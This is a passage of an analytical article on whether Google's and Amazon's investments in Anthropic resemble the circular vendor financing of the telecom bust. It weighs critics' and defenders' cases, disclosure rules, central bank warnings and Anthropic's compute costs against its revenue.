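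Yet the loans did not cause most of Lucent's decline. Its charges on customer financing came to about $2.6 billion over two years in which it lost $26 billion on its continuing business. Its revenue fell from $28.9 billion to $12.3 billion, which Lucent mainly blamed on spending cuts by large, established telephone companies. Customers' credit problems mattered much less. But the lending helped create the excess capacity that made those cuts possible, so the two causes are not entirely separate.

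If Lucent is the precedent, the risk that many AI customers cut their orders at the same time, after Google and Amazon have built data centres to serve them, is a bigger worry than the loss of Google's $40 billion.

### Swaps, sham sales and fraud

Accounts of the telecom bust often mix these loans with capacity swaps, which worked differently. In a swap, two network operators sold each other long-term rights to use part of their fibre-optic cables, often for similar sums. Each could then report a sale, although neither had found a new outside customer.

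The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Capacity Swaps by Global Crossing and Qwest* (2002) records that Global Crossing reported $720 million of "cash revenues" from the selling side of swaps in the first half of 2001. The company later concluded that it could not afford to connect about $1 billion of the capacity it had bought. In 2000, one of its sales executives had written that she worried about "buying something we don't really need to trade for the revenue". Qwest's capacity sales exceeded $1 billion in 2001, and more than two-thirds of that came from swaps.

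Lucent's borrowers generally wanted the equipment, and Lucent lost money when they failed to pay. In the worst swaps, the companies wanted the revenue and had little use for the capacity.

Whether such deals are fraudulent is a separate question, and in these cases it depended on concealment. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2004), alleged that Qwest had fraudulently recognised more than $3.8 billion of revenue from swaps, equipment sales and other transactions, using backdated contracts and secret side agreements. Qwest paid a $250 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations. Lucent's loans to customers were legal and appeared in its accounts, but the SEC (2004) alleged that the company had improperly recognised about $1.1 billion of revenue because staff hid side agreements and credits they had given to customers. Lucent also settled without admitting or denying the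 allegations.

AOL Time Warner's advertising business came closest to a sham version of Google's arrangement. According to the SEC (2005), the company gave other businesses the money to buy online advertising they would not otherwise have bought, then documented the funding and the purchase as separate, genuine transactions. In a later case against four of its executives, the SEC said the buyers "did not want or need" the advertising.

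Those cases suggest checking whether the customer wanted the product and whether the companies hid the connection. Anthropic clearly wants computing capacity, since it has also signed large contracts with Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Google and Amazon announced their investments and their supply of computing together, though Amazon played down how closely its investment was tied to the computing it supplied.

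The critics are arguing about whether legal deals can mislead investors, so showing that the deals are legal does not answer them. They do not allege fraud. Lee writes that "No fraud has been committed", Alberto accepts that the deals are legal, and Baker sees nothing wrong with a large company investing in a promising startup that is also its customer.

### How far the telecom comparison holds

Google and Amazon face the same temptation Lucent did. Each wants to report growing sales and can fund a customer that will then buy more from it. They differ from Lucent in the form of the funding and in who the customer is.

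Google and Amazon have mostly bought shares, while Lucent and Nortel mostly lent. Anthropic does not have to repay shareholders, so it cannot default on Google's investment as NETtel defaulted on Nortel's loan. That makes Anthropic safer but not Google's money, because shareholders are paid last when a company fails. The distinction is not absolute, since Nortel's customer financing could include equity, and Amazon still held $6.2 billion of convertible notes, a form of debt, in October.

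Other parts of the arrangement involve plenty of debt. Epoch AI, a research organisation, identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the data centres that Anthropic announced in November 2025, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Dina (2026) reports in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* that Google has promised to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it does not own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September. Dina describes this kind of promise, called a backstop, as a way for Google to sell its TPUs. It closely resembles the loan guarantees that Lucent gave its customers, and is the part of Google's conduct that best fits the telecom precedent.

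Google can afford a much larger loss than Lucent could. Lucent had promised $8.1 billion, more than five years of profit at its 2000 rate. Alphabet earned about $34 billion in the first quarter of 2026, excluding gains on the shares it holds, so its full $40 billion investment is a little more than one quarter's profit. The guarantees roughly double the amount it could lose. Amazon has promised less, but it has so little free cash flow that it can also afford to lose less.

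The customers differ even more. Lucent and Nortel lent heavily to young companies with unfinished networks, whereas Anthropic's run-rate revenue had grown from $1 billion in January 2025 to $30 billion by April 2026, according to The Next Web. This growth is the best reason to doubt that Anthropic will fail as NETtel did. It is less reassuring about a general downturn, because the established telephone companies also had plenty of revenue and still cut their orders. Anthropic's minimum commitments give it less freedom to do that, but a supplier can collect only what its customer is able to pay. Some of Nortel's struggling customers reduced the purchases they had promised.

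UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* rejected the telecom comparison in October 2025, partly because the circular deals were not overwhelmingly large. It estimated that OpenAI's deal with Nvidia might account for up to 13 percent of Nvidia's 2026 revenue. Anthropic's average minimum payment to Google is about 20 percent of Google Cloud's revenue at the first-quarter rate, so UBS's argument is weaker for Anthropic and Google. That share will shrink if Google Cloud keeps growing.

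In Global Finance's *AI’s Financial Circle Game*, Bryan Routledge, a finance professor at Carnegie Mellon University, also argues against the comparison, saying that capital is much more abundant than it was in the late 1990s. Anthropic can raise money from many sources besides its suppliers. But Nortel also found outside lenders easily in 2000, and most of them had withdrawn a year later.

For now, the two cases differ most in how the capacity is used. Global Crossing bought capacity that it could not afford to connect, in a market that already had too much. Anthropic was short of chips in April 2026 and was using what it had to train models and serve paying customers. But its contract with Google runs until 2033, and a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence of how much computing it will need by then.

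## The case that this is ordinary investment in a growing customer

Alphabet's executives had a chance to answer the critics when they took analysts' questions on 29 April 2026, five days after Google's investment became public. In the transcript of Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), nobody mentioned Anthropic or asked whether Google was funding its own sales. The closest question came from a Bank of America analyst, who asked whether $100 billion cloud deals with AI companies could be as profitable as the rest of Google Cloud. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, declined to discuss specific contracts and said that Google allocates its scarce capacity according to the return it expects on its capital.

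Amazon told Roytburg that its investment and its commercial relationship with Anthropic are separate. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had already rejected a broader version of the criticism in February, when he defended a plan to spend $200 billion on construction and equipment in 2026. He said Amazon was not spending just to increase its sales. "This isn't some sort of quixotic top-line grab," he said, according to CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings*.

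Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the fullest defence at a New York Times conference in December 2025. According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, he acknowledged that Anthropic had made some circular deals, though "not at the same scale as some other players", and explained why he thought such deals could be responsible. The rest of the defence has to come from the companies' results and outside analysts.

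### Google had other buyers

The defenders' best evidence is the shortage of compute. Pichai said on the April call that Google was "compute constrained" and that its cloud revenue would have been higher if it could have met demand. Google Cloud's customers were also exceeding their initial commitments by 45 percent. In July, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that demand still outpaced the company's investment in new capacity. The transcript in Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) also records an analyst saying that Google had turned to SpaceX for extra computing power.

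If Google could have sold the same capacity to someone else, its investment in Anthropic did not create the revenue, because Google Cloud would have reported similar sales anyway. This is a good answer to the claim that Google is buying its own revenue, even if Anthropic spends every dollar of the investment on Google Cloud.

Google Cloud's profits are consistent with ordinary investment in a growing customer. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, rose from 17.8 percent to 32.9 percent in the year to the first quarter. Third-quarter figures in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) work out to a margin of about 36 percent. Selling a lot of capacity cheaply to a customer Google funded would probably have put downward pressure on margins. But these figures cover all of Google Cloud, so a bad contract with Anthropic could be hidden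 among good ones with other customers.

The argument is weaker for capacity Google hasn't built yet. Google is supplying the 5 gigawatts over five years, so a shortage in April doesn't prove that other customers would have taken all of it. Defenders would need to show that Google would have built about as much without Anthropic's contract. Pichai's remarks don't establish that, so critics can still argue that circular deals encourage too much construction.

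Amazon's evidence of demand also may come largely from companies it has invested in. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) lists more than $225 billion of customer commitments for Trainium and describes one generation of the chip, Trainium3, as nearly fully subscribed. Converge Digest (2026) names the large buyers as Anthropic, with up to 5 gigawatts, and OpenAI, with about 2. Amazon has invested in both, and its cloud contracts with them are worth more than $200 billion. Some of that spending may go on other AWS services, but OpenAI's order is hardly independent evidence that Amazon could have sold Anthropic's chips to someone else. Uber, which also uses Trainium, is a better example, though presumably a much smaller customer.

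### What Google gets for its money

Google received shares in return for its cash. If the shares were worth what it paid, Google made an investment and a sale, and either could be profitable. Baker objects that "paying customers to buy your stuff is not profitable", which is true when the money is a gift. A shop that gives a customer $10 to buy goods that cost the shop $7, and gets nothing else in return, ends up $7 poorer.

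If Google had overpaid for its Anthropic shares, the excess would have worked as a hidden discount on Anthropic's cloud bill, and Google's reported cloud revenue would have been too high. But in April Google paid less than other investors were offering. They were offering to buy at a valuation of more than $800 billion, and at that valuation the shares Google bought for $10 billion would have cost roughly $23 billion. Whatever the reason for Google's lower price, it does not suggest that Google was secretly subsidising Anthropic.

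Defenders also point out that even Google's full $40 billion would cover only a third of the minimum that Anthropic must spend with Google. This helps their case only if most of the rest comes from people who pay to use Claude, since money from other suppliers would just extend the circular financing to more companies. There is some early support for this in the prospectus, which Mowshowitz reads as showing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, before the largest cloud payments fall due.

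None of this addresses the complaint about paper profits, which can arise even when the price is fair. A fall in the value of the shares also reduces profit. Alphabet reported a net loss of $8.66 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter, and its net income fell 24 percent although Google Cloud's revenue doubled. Xinhua does not say how much of the loss came from Anthropic.

### Investors and lenders with nothing to sell

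Investors other than Anthropic's suppliers were also willing to fund it, which makes the critics' case much weaker. These investors supplied most of the money in the May funding round, at more than twice the valuation at which Google had invested in April, and the public bought shares at an even higher valuation in November.

Lenders may judge the business better than shareholders do, because a shareholder can make money by selling to someone more optimistic, while a lender can hope for little more than repayment with interest. Epoch AI examined $34.5 billion of borrowing that pays for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, then uses Anthropic's payments to repay the lenders.

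Broadcom has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of this debt, up to a limit, if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no such protection. They charge 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest protected part, and are repaid after the protected lenders. They have judged that Anthropic's payments and the equipment's resale value are enough to lend against.

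That supports the defenders' case, but it covers only 13 percent of the borrowing. For the rest, lenders had the support of a supplier that profits when Anthropic uses more TPUs. Epoch AI concludes that institutions will lend against an AI company's promises "at least if more established organizations" take on part of the risk. This does not refute Baker's claim that the suppliers' involvement attracts other people's money. To do that, defenders would need to know what outsiders would have paid or lent if Google, Amazon and Broadcom had not been involved.

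### Several suppliers, most of them investors

Anthropic buys computing power from several suppliers, which suggests that it does not buy from Google only because Google funds it. Muppidi, Pau and Weinberg report in *Anthropic’s CFO Wields Power Behind the Scenes* that Krishna Rao began pushing for more suppliers when he became finance chief in 2024. Anthropic now uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and DIGITIMES describes it as the only leading AI developer with models on all three of the largest clouds. According to Outlook Business, it has also rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has 300 megawatts of capacity and 220,000 Nvidia chips.

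Anthropic seems to have bought this capacity because it needed it. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes the rush to buy to unexpected demand for Claude Code and another Claude product, Cowork. Anthropic also has a strong reason not to order chips just to please a shareholder. Amodei said in February that even a slight miscalculation in its spending could sink the company (Fortune, 2026). Fortune called Anthropic's plans cautious beside those of the large cloud companies, though that description is harder to accept after $517 billion of deals.

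Using several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms, provided that Anthropic can move its work between different chips. It does much less to reduce the circular financing, because Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic or promised to. If Anthropic moved work from Google to Amazon, it would still be paying a shareholder. Anthropic also doesn't treat its suppliers equally. In its April announcement with Amazon, it still called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider" for its most important work.

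### Needing chips before the income arrives

Amodei based his defence on timing. Data centres can take years to set up, and an AI company has to order them before it knows how quickly its sales will grow. He called this a "real dilemma" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). A supplier can help by investing at the start, and the AI company then pays its share of the cost as its revenue grows.

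*Sources* reports that he put the cost of a 1-gigawatt data centre at roughly $10 billion over five years. He more likely meant $10 billion a year, since the usual industry estimate is about $50 billion in total. At that rate, one gigawatt would have cost Anthropic more each year than its run-rate revenue at the end of 2025, about $9 billion, so it could not have paid for several gigawatts from sales. Its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so a supplier that had funded it early would have been right to expect growth.

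Suppliers such as Lucent financed customers for this reason long before AI. The precedent shows that the practice is ordinary, but its safety depends on revenue arriving before the bills are due. TeamDay's *Dario Amodei on AI's 'Cone of Uncertainty' Problem* summarises Amodei as saying that such deals become dangerous when a company makes so many that it needs $200 billion of revenue a year by 2027.

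He was criticising competitors, and his remark about Anthropic's smaller scale was more persuasive in December 2025 than it is now. Within five months, Google and Amazon had offered Anthropic up to $65 billion.

### Why Google wanted the deal

If Google had plenty of other buyers, it did not need to fund Anthropic to fill its data centres. It must then have wanted more than the cloud revenue. The investment makes most sense as a way to win users for its TPUs and to protect itself if Claude beats Gemini, Google's family of AI models.

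Google wants more companies to use its TPUs, which compete with Nvidia's chips. Pichai told analysts in April that outside sales bring economies of scale, which help Google pay for the next generation. Google was also about to start installing TPUs in some customers' own data centres. Anthropic's use of TPUs shows other buyers that a leading AI developer can rely on them. The Next Web argues that Google also wants TPUs to become so deeply embedded in Anthropic's systems that switching would cost too much.

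Startmag's *What Google will do with Anthropic (and vice versa)* adds that Google needs cloud revenue to offset a slowdown in online advertising. This claim is less convincing, since Google Search revenue grew 19 percent in the first quarter.

Google had good reason to worry about Gemini. The Next Web reported in April that Claude had 32 percent of the market for models that businesses build into their own software, ahead of OpenAI's 25 percent. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had set up a "strike team" to catch up with Claude in coding, and Pichai acknowledged in July that Google needed to improve at it. If businesses choose Claude over Gemini, Google can still earn money from its Anthropic shares, from renting out chips and from reselling Claude. El Folio's *Anthropic* (2026) calls this a three-way business.

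Google could lose by investing in Anthropic, contrary to The Next Web's claim that it could lose only by not investing. Google owns about 13 percent of Anthropic, so gains on its shares would make up for only part of what it lost if Gemini failed. The investment also offers little protection if overall demand for AI disappoints, because Gemini, Google Cloud and the Anthropic shares would all do badly. Google was also not investing spare cash, since Alphabet's debt rose from about $16 billion to about $100 billion in the year to July and it sold new shares.

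The two companies' interests can also conflict. Pichai said in July that Google's first priority in allocating TPUs was its own development of advanced AI. Anthropic therefore depends on a supplier that competes with it and puts its own needs first. This is another good reason for Anthropic to buy from Amazon and SpaceX too.

Google wants a well-known user for its chips and a stake in a rival. These motives make its investment easier to defend, but they also make its sales to Anthropic harder to interpret. Google may offer Anthropic terms it would refuse to anyone else, and the sales would then be weaker evidence of what ordinary customers would pay. The Decoder noted after the April results that Google does not disclose how much of its booked cloud business comes from AI companies it has funded.

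In July, Pichai called demand for Google Cloud "strong, diversified" and put the backlog at $514 billion, according to AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Alphabet Inc Earnings Call* (2026). When an analyst asked for more detail, Ashkenazi said that the vast majority came from cloud agreements and the rest from sales of TPU systems. This breakdown is by product, so an investor still could not tell how diversified the backlog would be without Anthropic.

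## The case that the trouble is concentration and poor disclosure

A third group of critics accepts that Anthropic needs the computing power it buys and that its customers want Claude. These critics worry that a few companies now fund, supply and buy from one another, and that outsiders cannot measure how much each depends on the rest. Most are central bankers, regulators and financial analysts, and they usually write about the whole AI industry, not just Google and Anthropic.

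People who worry about concentration and poor disclosure put less weight on Google's shareholding than people who say the money goes in a circle. If Google sold all its Anthropic shares tomorrow, it would no longer be funding its own customer, but the two companies would depend on each other almost as much as before. Anthropic would still owe Google at least $121.3 billion for computing, and Google would still be building data centres to supply it.

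They disagree with the defenders about what outsiders can know. The defenders rely on the compute shortage and Google Cloud's rising margins, but that evidence comes from Google and covers all its cloud customers together. A deal that makes sense for both companies can still add to the risk for everyone else if many other companies have signed similar deals with the same few partners.

### IDC's test: do businesses keep paying?

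Eric Newmark, who runs business-software research at the market research firm IDC, wrote in the firm's *Do AI Markets Face a Circular Financing Problem?* (2026) that "genuine demand for compute at scale is not in dispute". He objected that the AI companies' reported revenue mixes this demand with money from their suppliers. He argued that outsiders can hardly separate the two because none of the companies has an incentive to publish a breakdown.

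Newmark therefore looks at business applications, such as accounting, payroll and purchasing software. If a finance chief buys an AI feature and later renews the contract, the company has presumably found it useful, and the seller did not fund the purchase. He expects this spending to determine whether the investment in chips and data centres was justified.

On that test, the evidence in June 2026 was mixed. IDC forecast that AI spending would grow 31.9 percent a year and reach $1.3 trillion in 2029. But few of the organisations it surveyed reported measurable financial results from their AI projects, even though individual workers had often become more productive.

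Newmark also points out that sellers of infrastructure tend to profit before sellers of applications. Cisco, which made networking equipment, briefly became the world's most valuable company in March 2000, and companies such as Amazon and Salesforce later grew far larger. This history is less comforting for investors than for software companies, because people who bought Cisco shares at the peak lost heavily even though demand for the internet was real.

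Renewals are worth watching, but packaged business software is too narrow a category to track. Many businesses buy Claude directly from Anthropic, often to write code, and Newmark says AI agents are becoming the new business applications. Anthropic's $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter is therefore part of the evidence he is asking for, and it suggests many customers are willing to pay. It doesn't show how many will renew, or which companies would lose money if they didn't.

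### The central banks' warnings

In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The report focuses mainly on how trouble spreads, arguing that the rapid growth of this financing is tying more of the global financial system together, so stress in one area is more likely to reach another. The Bank also said that AI investment had supported global growth and that the UK financial system had been resilient.

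EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explained that one company can finance a project, supply it and buy its services, while long-term contracts help the project borrow from others. A lender might therefore believe that several independent businesses back its loan when they all depend on the same company.

The US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England published estimates of these commitments within two weeks of each other. The Fed found that seven companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom, had more than $3 trillion of commitments that did not appear as debt in their accounts. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Michael Barr, a Fed governor, as saying that "it is hard to know where risk resides".

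The European Central Bank put commitments outside the companies' accounts at more than $4 trillion, according to Lichtenberg's *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (2026). The Bank of England's total was also more than $4 trillion, but it included ordinary debt, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The estimates may cover different companies, so they don't necessarily conflict, but a reader cannot easily reconcile them.

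The Fed calculated these totals by adding up future payments at face value, and it warned against comparing them directly with debt. They are not forecasts of losses. They are also of little use for assessing Anthropic's deal with Google, because they measure what the large technology companies have promised to others and would not include the $121.3 billion minimum that Anthropic has promised to Google.

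The *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, came closer to measuring the circular part. It divided the industry's announced multi-year commitments into circular and arm's-length deals. It concluded that circular deals, together with leases on data centres built by third parties, made up "a sizeable share" of the industry's financing and future revenue. It also found that companies typically disclosed the terms poorly, which creates a risk of borrowers pledging the same asset to more than one lender.

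The BIS counted commitments announced by April 2026, and the sources for its charts include CNBC and The Wall Street Journal. Even an institution owned by central banks apparently had to rely partly on press reports, which can be hard to match with the filings, as with The Information's $200 billion figure.

The BIS also gave a reason to worry about deals that look sensible individually. Its economists modelled a contest in which companies believe only a few of them will win the AI market. Each has a reason to spend more, but as they all do, the industry's total return after costs shrinks, and it can turn negative if AI disappoints. In August, Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, made a related point to the G20 governments. In a passage quoted by MLex, a regulatory news service, he singled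 out the growing cross-investment between AI companies and large technology companies.

### What the FTC found in 2025, and what has happened since

In January 2024, the FTC opened its inquiry into partnerships such as Anthropic's with Google and Amazon. It used a law that lets it order companies to provide information for a study, so its staff could see terms that investors could not.

Besides the cloud-spending requirement, the FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes the cloud companies' rights to share in the developers' revenue and, to varying degrees, to be consulted, exercise control or demand exclusivity. The developers received large amounts of computing at discounted rates, so special terms for Anthropic would not be new.

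The FTC staff were studying competition, not financial reporting. One of their concerns was that the partnerships could make it harder for other AI developers to get computing power and skilled engineers. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

The study came out on 17 January 2025, three days before the US administration changed. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman that month, partly dissented, and the law firm Troutman (2025) notes that his fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him. In *FTC Report On AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, the lawyers Mackowski, Wise and Liberatore (2025) nevertheless thought that the study and the commissioners' statements gave clues to future enforcement.

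The partnerships have grown much larger since then. Tech Monitor put Alphabet's investment in Anthropic at $2.55 billion at the time of the study, and Google paid about $30 billion more in 2026. Anthropic's minimum commitments now serve the same purpose as the old spending requirement.

The official response has remained focused on competition. Lee reports that the FTC and the US Department of Justice are reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors, including investments made in cloud credits. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden have argued that the partnerships are effectively mergers. Investors cannot learn from any of this how much of Google Cloud's revenue comes from Anthropic.

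### Eighteen ties, four named by both sides

Anthropic's prospectus gave outsiders a new way to investigate its ties to its partners. On 13 November 2026, Cape Fear Advisors compared the amended prospectus with everything those partners had filed with the SEC that year. It counted each relationship separately, so Google's shareholding and cloud contract were two ties, and checked whether each side named the other.

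It found eighteen ties. Only four appeared in both sides' filings: those with Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and Nscale, a young data-centre company. Eight appeared only in Anthropic's filings, four only in its partners' filings, and two in neither. One of those two was a contract with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, which CoreWeave had announced in a press release.

The four-of-eighteen result is less alarming than it looks, because at least one side named sixteen of the ties. An investor can learn the size of the Google contract from Anthropic's prospectus, even though Alphabet never mentions it. But the partners named only eight ties in their filings, so anyone who read those filings and not the prospectus would have missed more than half. The count also gives a small contract the same weight as a huge one.

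The Google cloud contract is not among the four because Alphabet does not name Anthropic anywhere in its 2026 filings, although Anthropic names Google. Alphabet includes the contract in Google Cloud's total backlog.

Cape Fear Advisors found that suppliers generally named Anthropic when its business was large compared with their revenue. The table compares each contract's average yearly value with the supplier's total revenue.

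| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of revenue | Names Anthropic in any 2026 filing? | Names it in the latest quarterly report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale | About 2,300 percent | Yes | None filed yet |
| SpaceX | 63 percent | Yes | No, "Customer B" |
| Broadcom | 39 percent | Yes | No, "our customer" |
| Akamai | 39 percent | Yes | Yes |
| Alphabet | 4.1 percent | No | No |
| Microsoft | 2.1 percent | No | No |
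| Amazon | 1.5 percent | Yes | Yes |

Akamai, an internet-services company, has an $11.6 billion contract with Anthropic that is large enough to matter greatly to it. Akamai names Anthropic, but Anthropic doesn't name Akamai in its prospectus. The reverse is true of Alphabet, which doesn't name Anthropic, though Anthropic names it. Amazon is the exception to this pattern because it does name Anthropic, which shows that Alphabet could too if it chose to.

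The percentages are also some of the best evidence of concentration. Several smaller suppliers depend on Anthropic far more than Google does, so a cut in Anthropic's spending could hurt them long before it seriously hurt Alphabet.

Disclosures can be unclear even when they name the partner. On 30 September, Amazon valued its Anthropic convertible notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal because a borrower's valuation reflects its own credit risk, but neither company explains the $15.7 billion gap in its filings.

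### What the rules require

US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides at least a tenth of its revenue, but they do not require it to name that customer. Google's contract with Anthropic is well below that threshold, at about 4 percent of Alphabet's revenue. Even the $40 billion a year implied by The Information's report would have been just under a tenth.

The rule compares the customer with the whole company, so a large supplier can avoid disclosing a customer that is very important to one of its divisions. Alphabet still earns most of its money from advertising. If Google Cloud were a separate company, it would probably have to disclose a customer of Anthropic's size, because the average minimum payment was about a fifth of Google Cloud's revenue at the first-quarter rate.

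Companies must also file contracts that are material to investors, but most contracts made in the ordinary course of business are exempt unless the company depends substantially on them. Cape Fear Advisors found that SEC staff had asked SpaceX in May whether it had considered filing its agreement to supply Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic filed neither its Google nor its Amazon cloud contract. It could argue that it has several suppliers and does not depend substantially on any one of them, though that is hard to argue about a $121.3 billion commitment. The SEC publishes its correspondence after a review ends, so outsiders may eventually learn whether its staff asked Anthropic about filing the cloud contracts.

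A different rule keeps Google and Amazon out of the prospectus sections on Anthropic's main shareholders and related-party dealings. Those sections cover holders of voting shares, and the two companies hold non-voting shares. Together they owned about 28 percent of Anthropic after the IPO. The prospectus describes their contracts elsewhere, but someone who reads only the related-party section would miss Anthropic's most important business relationships.

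Lee, who thinks the money does go in a circle, also wants better disclosure. She proposes that companies separately report gains on shares they hold in their cloud customers. This would make Alphabet's profits easier to interpret, but it would not show how much of Google Cloud's sales come from Anthropic.

Google could publish that share without revealing its prices. Microsoft has confirmed that OpenAI accounts for about 45 percent of its backlog, which is an exception to Newmark's claim that these companies have no incentive to give a breakdown. A similar figure from Google would let investors judge how much it depends on Anthropic, though it would remain dependent until Google Cloud found more customers of that size.

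## How much of Anthropic's computing bill its suppliers fund

Critics say that Google and Amazon pay for much of the computing they sell to Anthropic, and defenders say that Claude's users pay for it. No one can settle this by tracing payments, because cash is interchangeable. Anthropic would be in the same position whether it paid its Google bill with customers' money and its salaries with Google's money, or the reverse.

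Two comparisons can still help show how much of the bill suppliers fund. The first compares the cash a supplier has invested in Anthropic with what Anthropic pays that supplier, which gives the largest share of the bill that the supplier could have funded. The second checks whether Anthropic could have paid the bill without that cash. They give similar answers for Anthropic's early years but very different ones for 2026.

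### Investment as a share of the cloud contracts

The table compares the amount each company has invested or offered to invest in Anthropic with the minimum Anthropic must spend with that company. The percentages in brackets show the first amount as a share of the second.

| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum Anthropic must spend | $121.3 billion | $110.0 billion |
| First investment under the April deal | $10 billion (8 percent) | $5 billion (5 percent) |
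| Invested by 20 November | About $30 billion (25 percent) | About $10 billion (9 percent) |
| Full amount offered | $40 billion (33 percent) | $25 billion (23 percent) |

Even if Google invests everything it promised, Anthropic will have to get the other $81 billion elsewhere. If Anthropic buys more than the minimum, Google's investment will cover a smaller share of the bill.

These percentages are a poor guide to the share funded in any single year, because Google paid its $30 billion within months and Anthropic will pay its bills over seven years. At the contract's average of $16.5 billion a year, Google's $30 billion would cover roughly the first 22 months. Amazon's $10 billion would cover about 11 months of Anthropic's contract with Amazon. The money would probably last longer, because the suppliers are still building much of the capacity and the early bills are likely to be below average.

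### When sales could not pay the bill

Amazon's funding mattered most when Anthropic had few customers. By Lee's figures, the $8 billion was about twice what Anthropic spent on AWS from January 2024 to September 2025. The prospectus shows that Anthropic could not have paid that bill from its sales.

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Its AWS bill for 2024 was $1.35 billion, three and a half times its revenue. In the first nine months of 2025, revenue rose to $2.5 billion, but AWS cost $2.7 billion. Compute from all suppliers cost $4.4 billion, according to *Anthropic*, by the research firm Sacra (2026).

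Investors therefore had to cover the difference, and Amazon's $8 billion was enough to pay the whole AWS bill, although some of it may have arrived after September 2025. EconoTimes found in Amazon's accounts that the company paid the money between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025. Other investors put $13 billion into Anthropic in September 2025, too late to pay for most of this computing.

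The critics' description fits 2024 and most of 2025, when Anthropic's sales were too small to cover its AWS bill but Amazon's investment was large enough. Another investor could have taken Amazon's place, but it would have had to risk billions of dollars on a company with less than $400 million of annual revenue.

OpenAI was in a similar position in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors cites accounts, obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron, in which close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs went to Microsoft, which is both an investor in OpenAI and its largest compute supplier. OpenAI's revenue that year was $13.07 billion, so its customers could not have paid the Microsoft bill by themselves.

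### When sales overtook the bill

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute. A year later, it spent 55 percent of its revenue on compute, and revenue had reached $16.3 billion for the half. Zinner cites the prospectus's explanation that revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity Anthropic had already committed to buy.

The improvement partly reversed in the third quarter, when Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.956 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Bloomberg had earlier put revenue slightly lower, at $16.8 billion. The compute figures below for the first two quarters are estimates calculated from totals and ratios that Anthropic and Sacra published.

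| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | About $3.4 billion | 72 percent | Loss of about $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | About $5.6 billion | 48 percent | Profit of $974 million |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 percent | Loss of $567 million |

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew 47 percent between the second and third quarters, down from 144 percent between the first and second. Compute costs rose 77 percent in the third quarter. The loss was not a complete surprise, because Anthropic had warned investors that it might not stay profitable as its compute commitments came due, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

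Anthropic gave two main reasons for the loss. It spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which cost much more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The short-term compute is useful evidence about demand. It accounts for about half of the quarter's compute bill, and Anthropic paid extra to get it quickly. A company buying chips mainly to return its shareholders' money to them would have little reason to pay extra for speed.

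Cash flow is a better measure than profit of whether Anthropic could pay its bills. According to Sacra, its operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026. They used a net $2 billion in the same period of 2025. A company can report a loss and still have positive cash flow because some expenses, such as paying employees in shares, don't use cash. Anthropic's share payments came to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026.

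The $6.6 billion may make Anthropic's finances look somewhat better than they were, because companies report spending on equipment, and some lease payments, separately from operating cash flow. Anthropic may also have used chips in September and paid for them in October. But it had more than $33 billion of revenue in nine months and $18.8 billion of compute costs, so customers were paying enough to cover the compute despite any small differences in timing.

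Customers were also paying Anthropic more, on average, than it spent on the computing needed to serve them. Anthropic's compute bill includes training new models as well as answering customers' requests, so if the whole bill was 58 percent of revenue in the third quarter, the part spent on answering requests was smaller than that. Sacra warns that the total is not enough to calculate Anthropic's gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of providing the service.

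### Money that stayed in the bank

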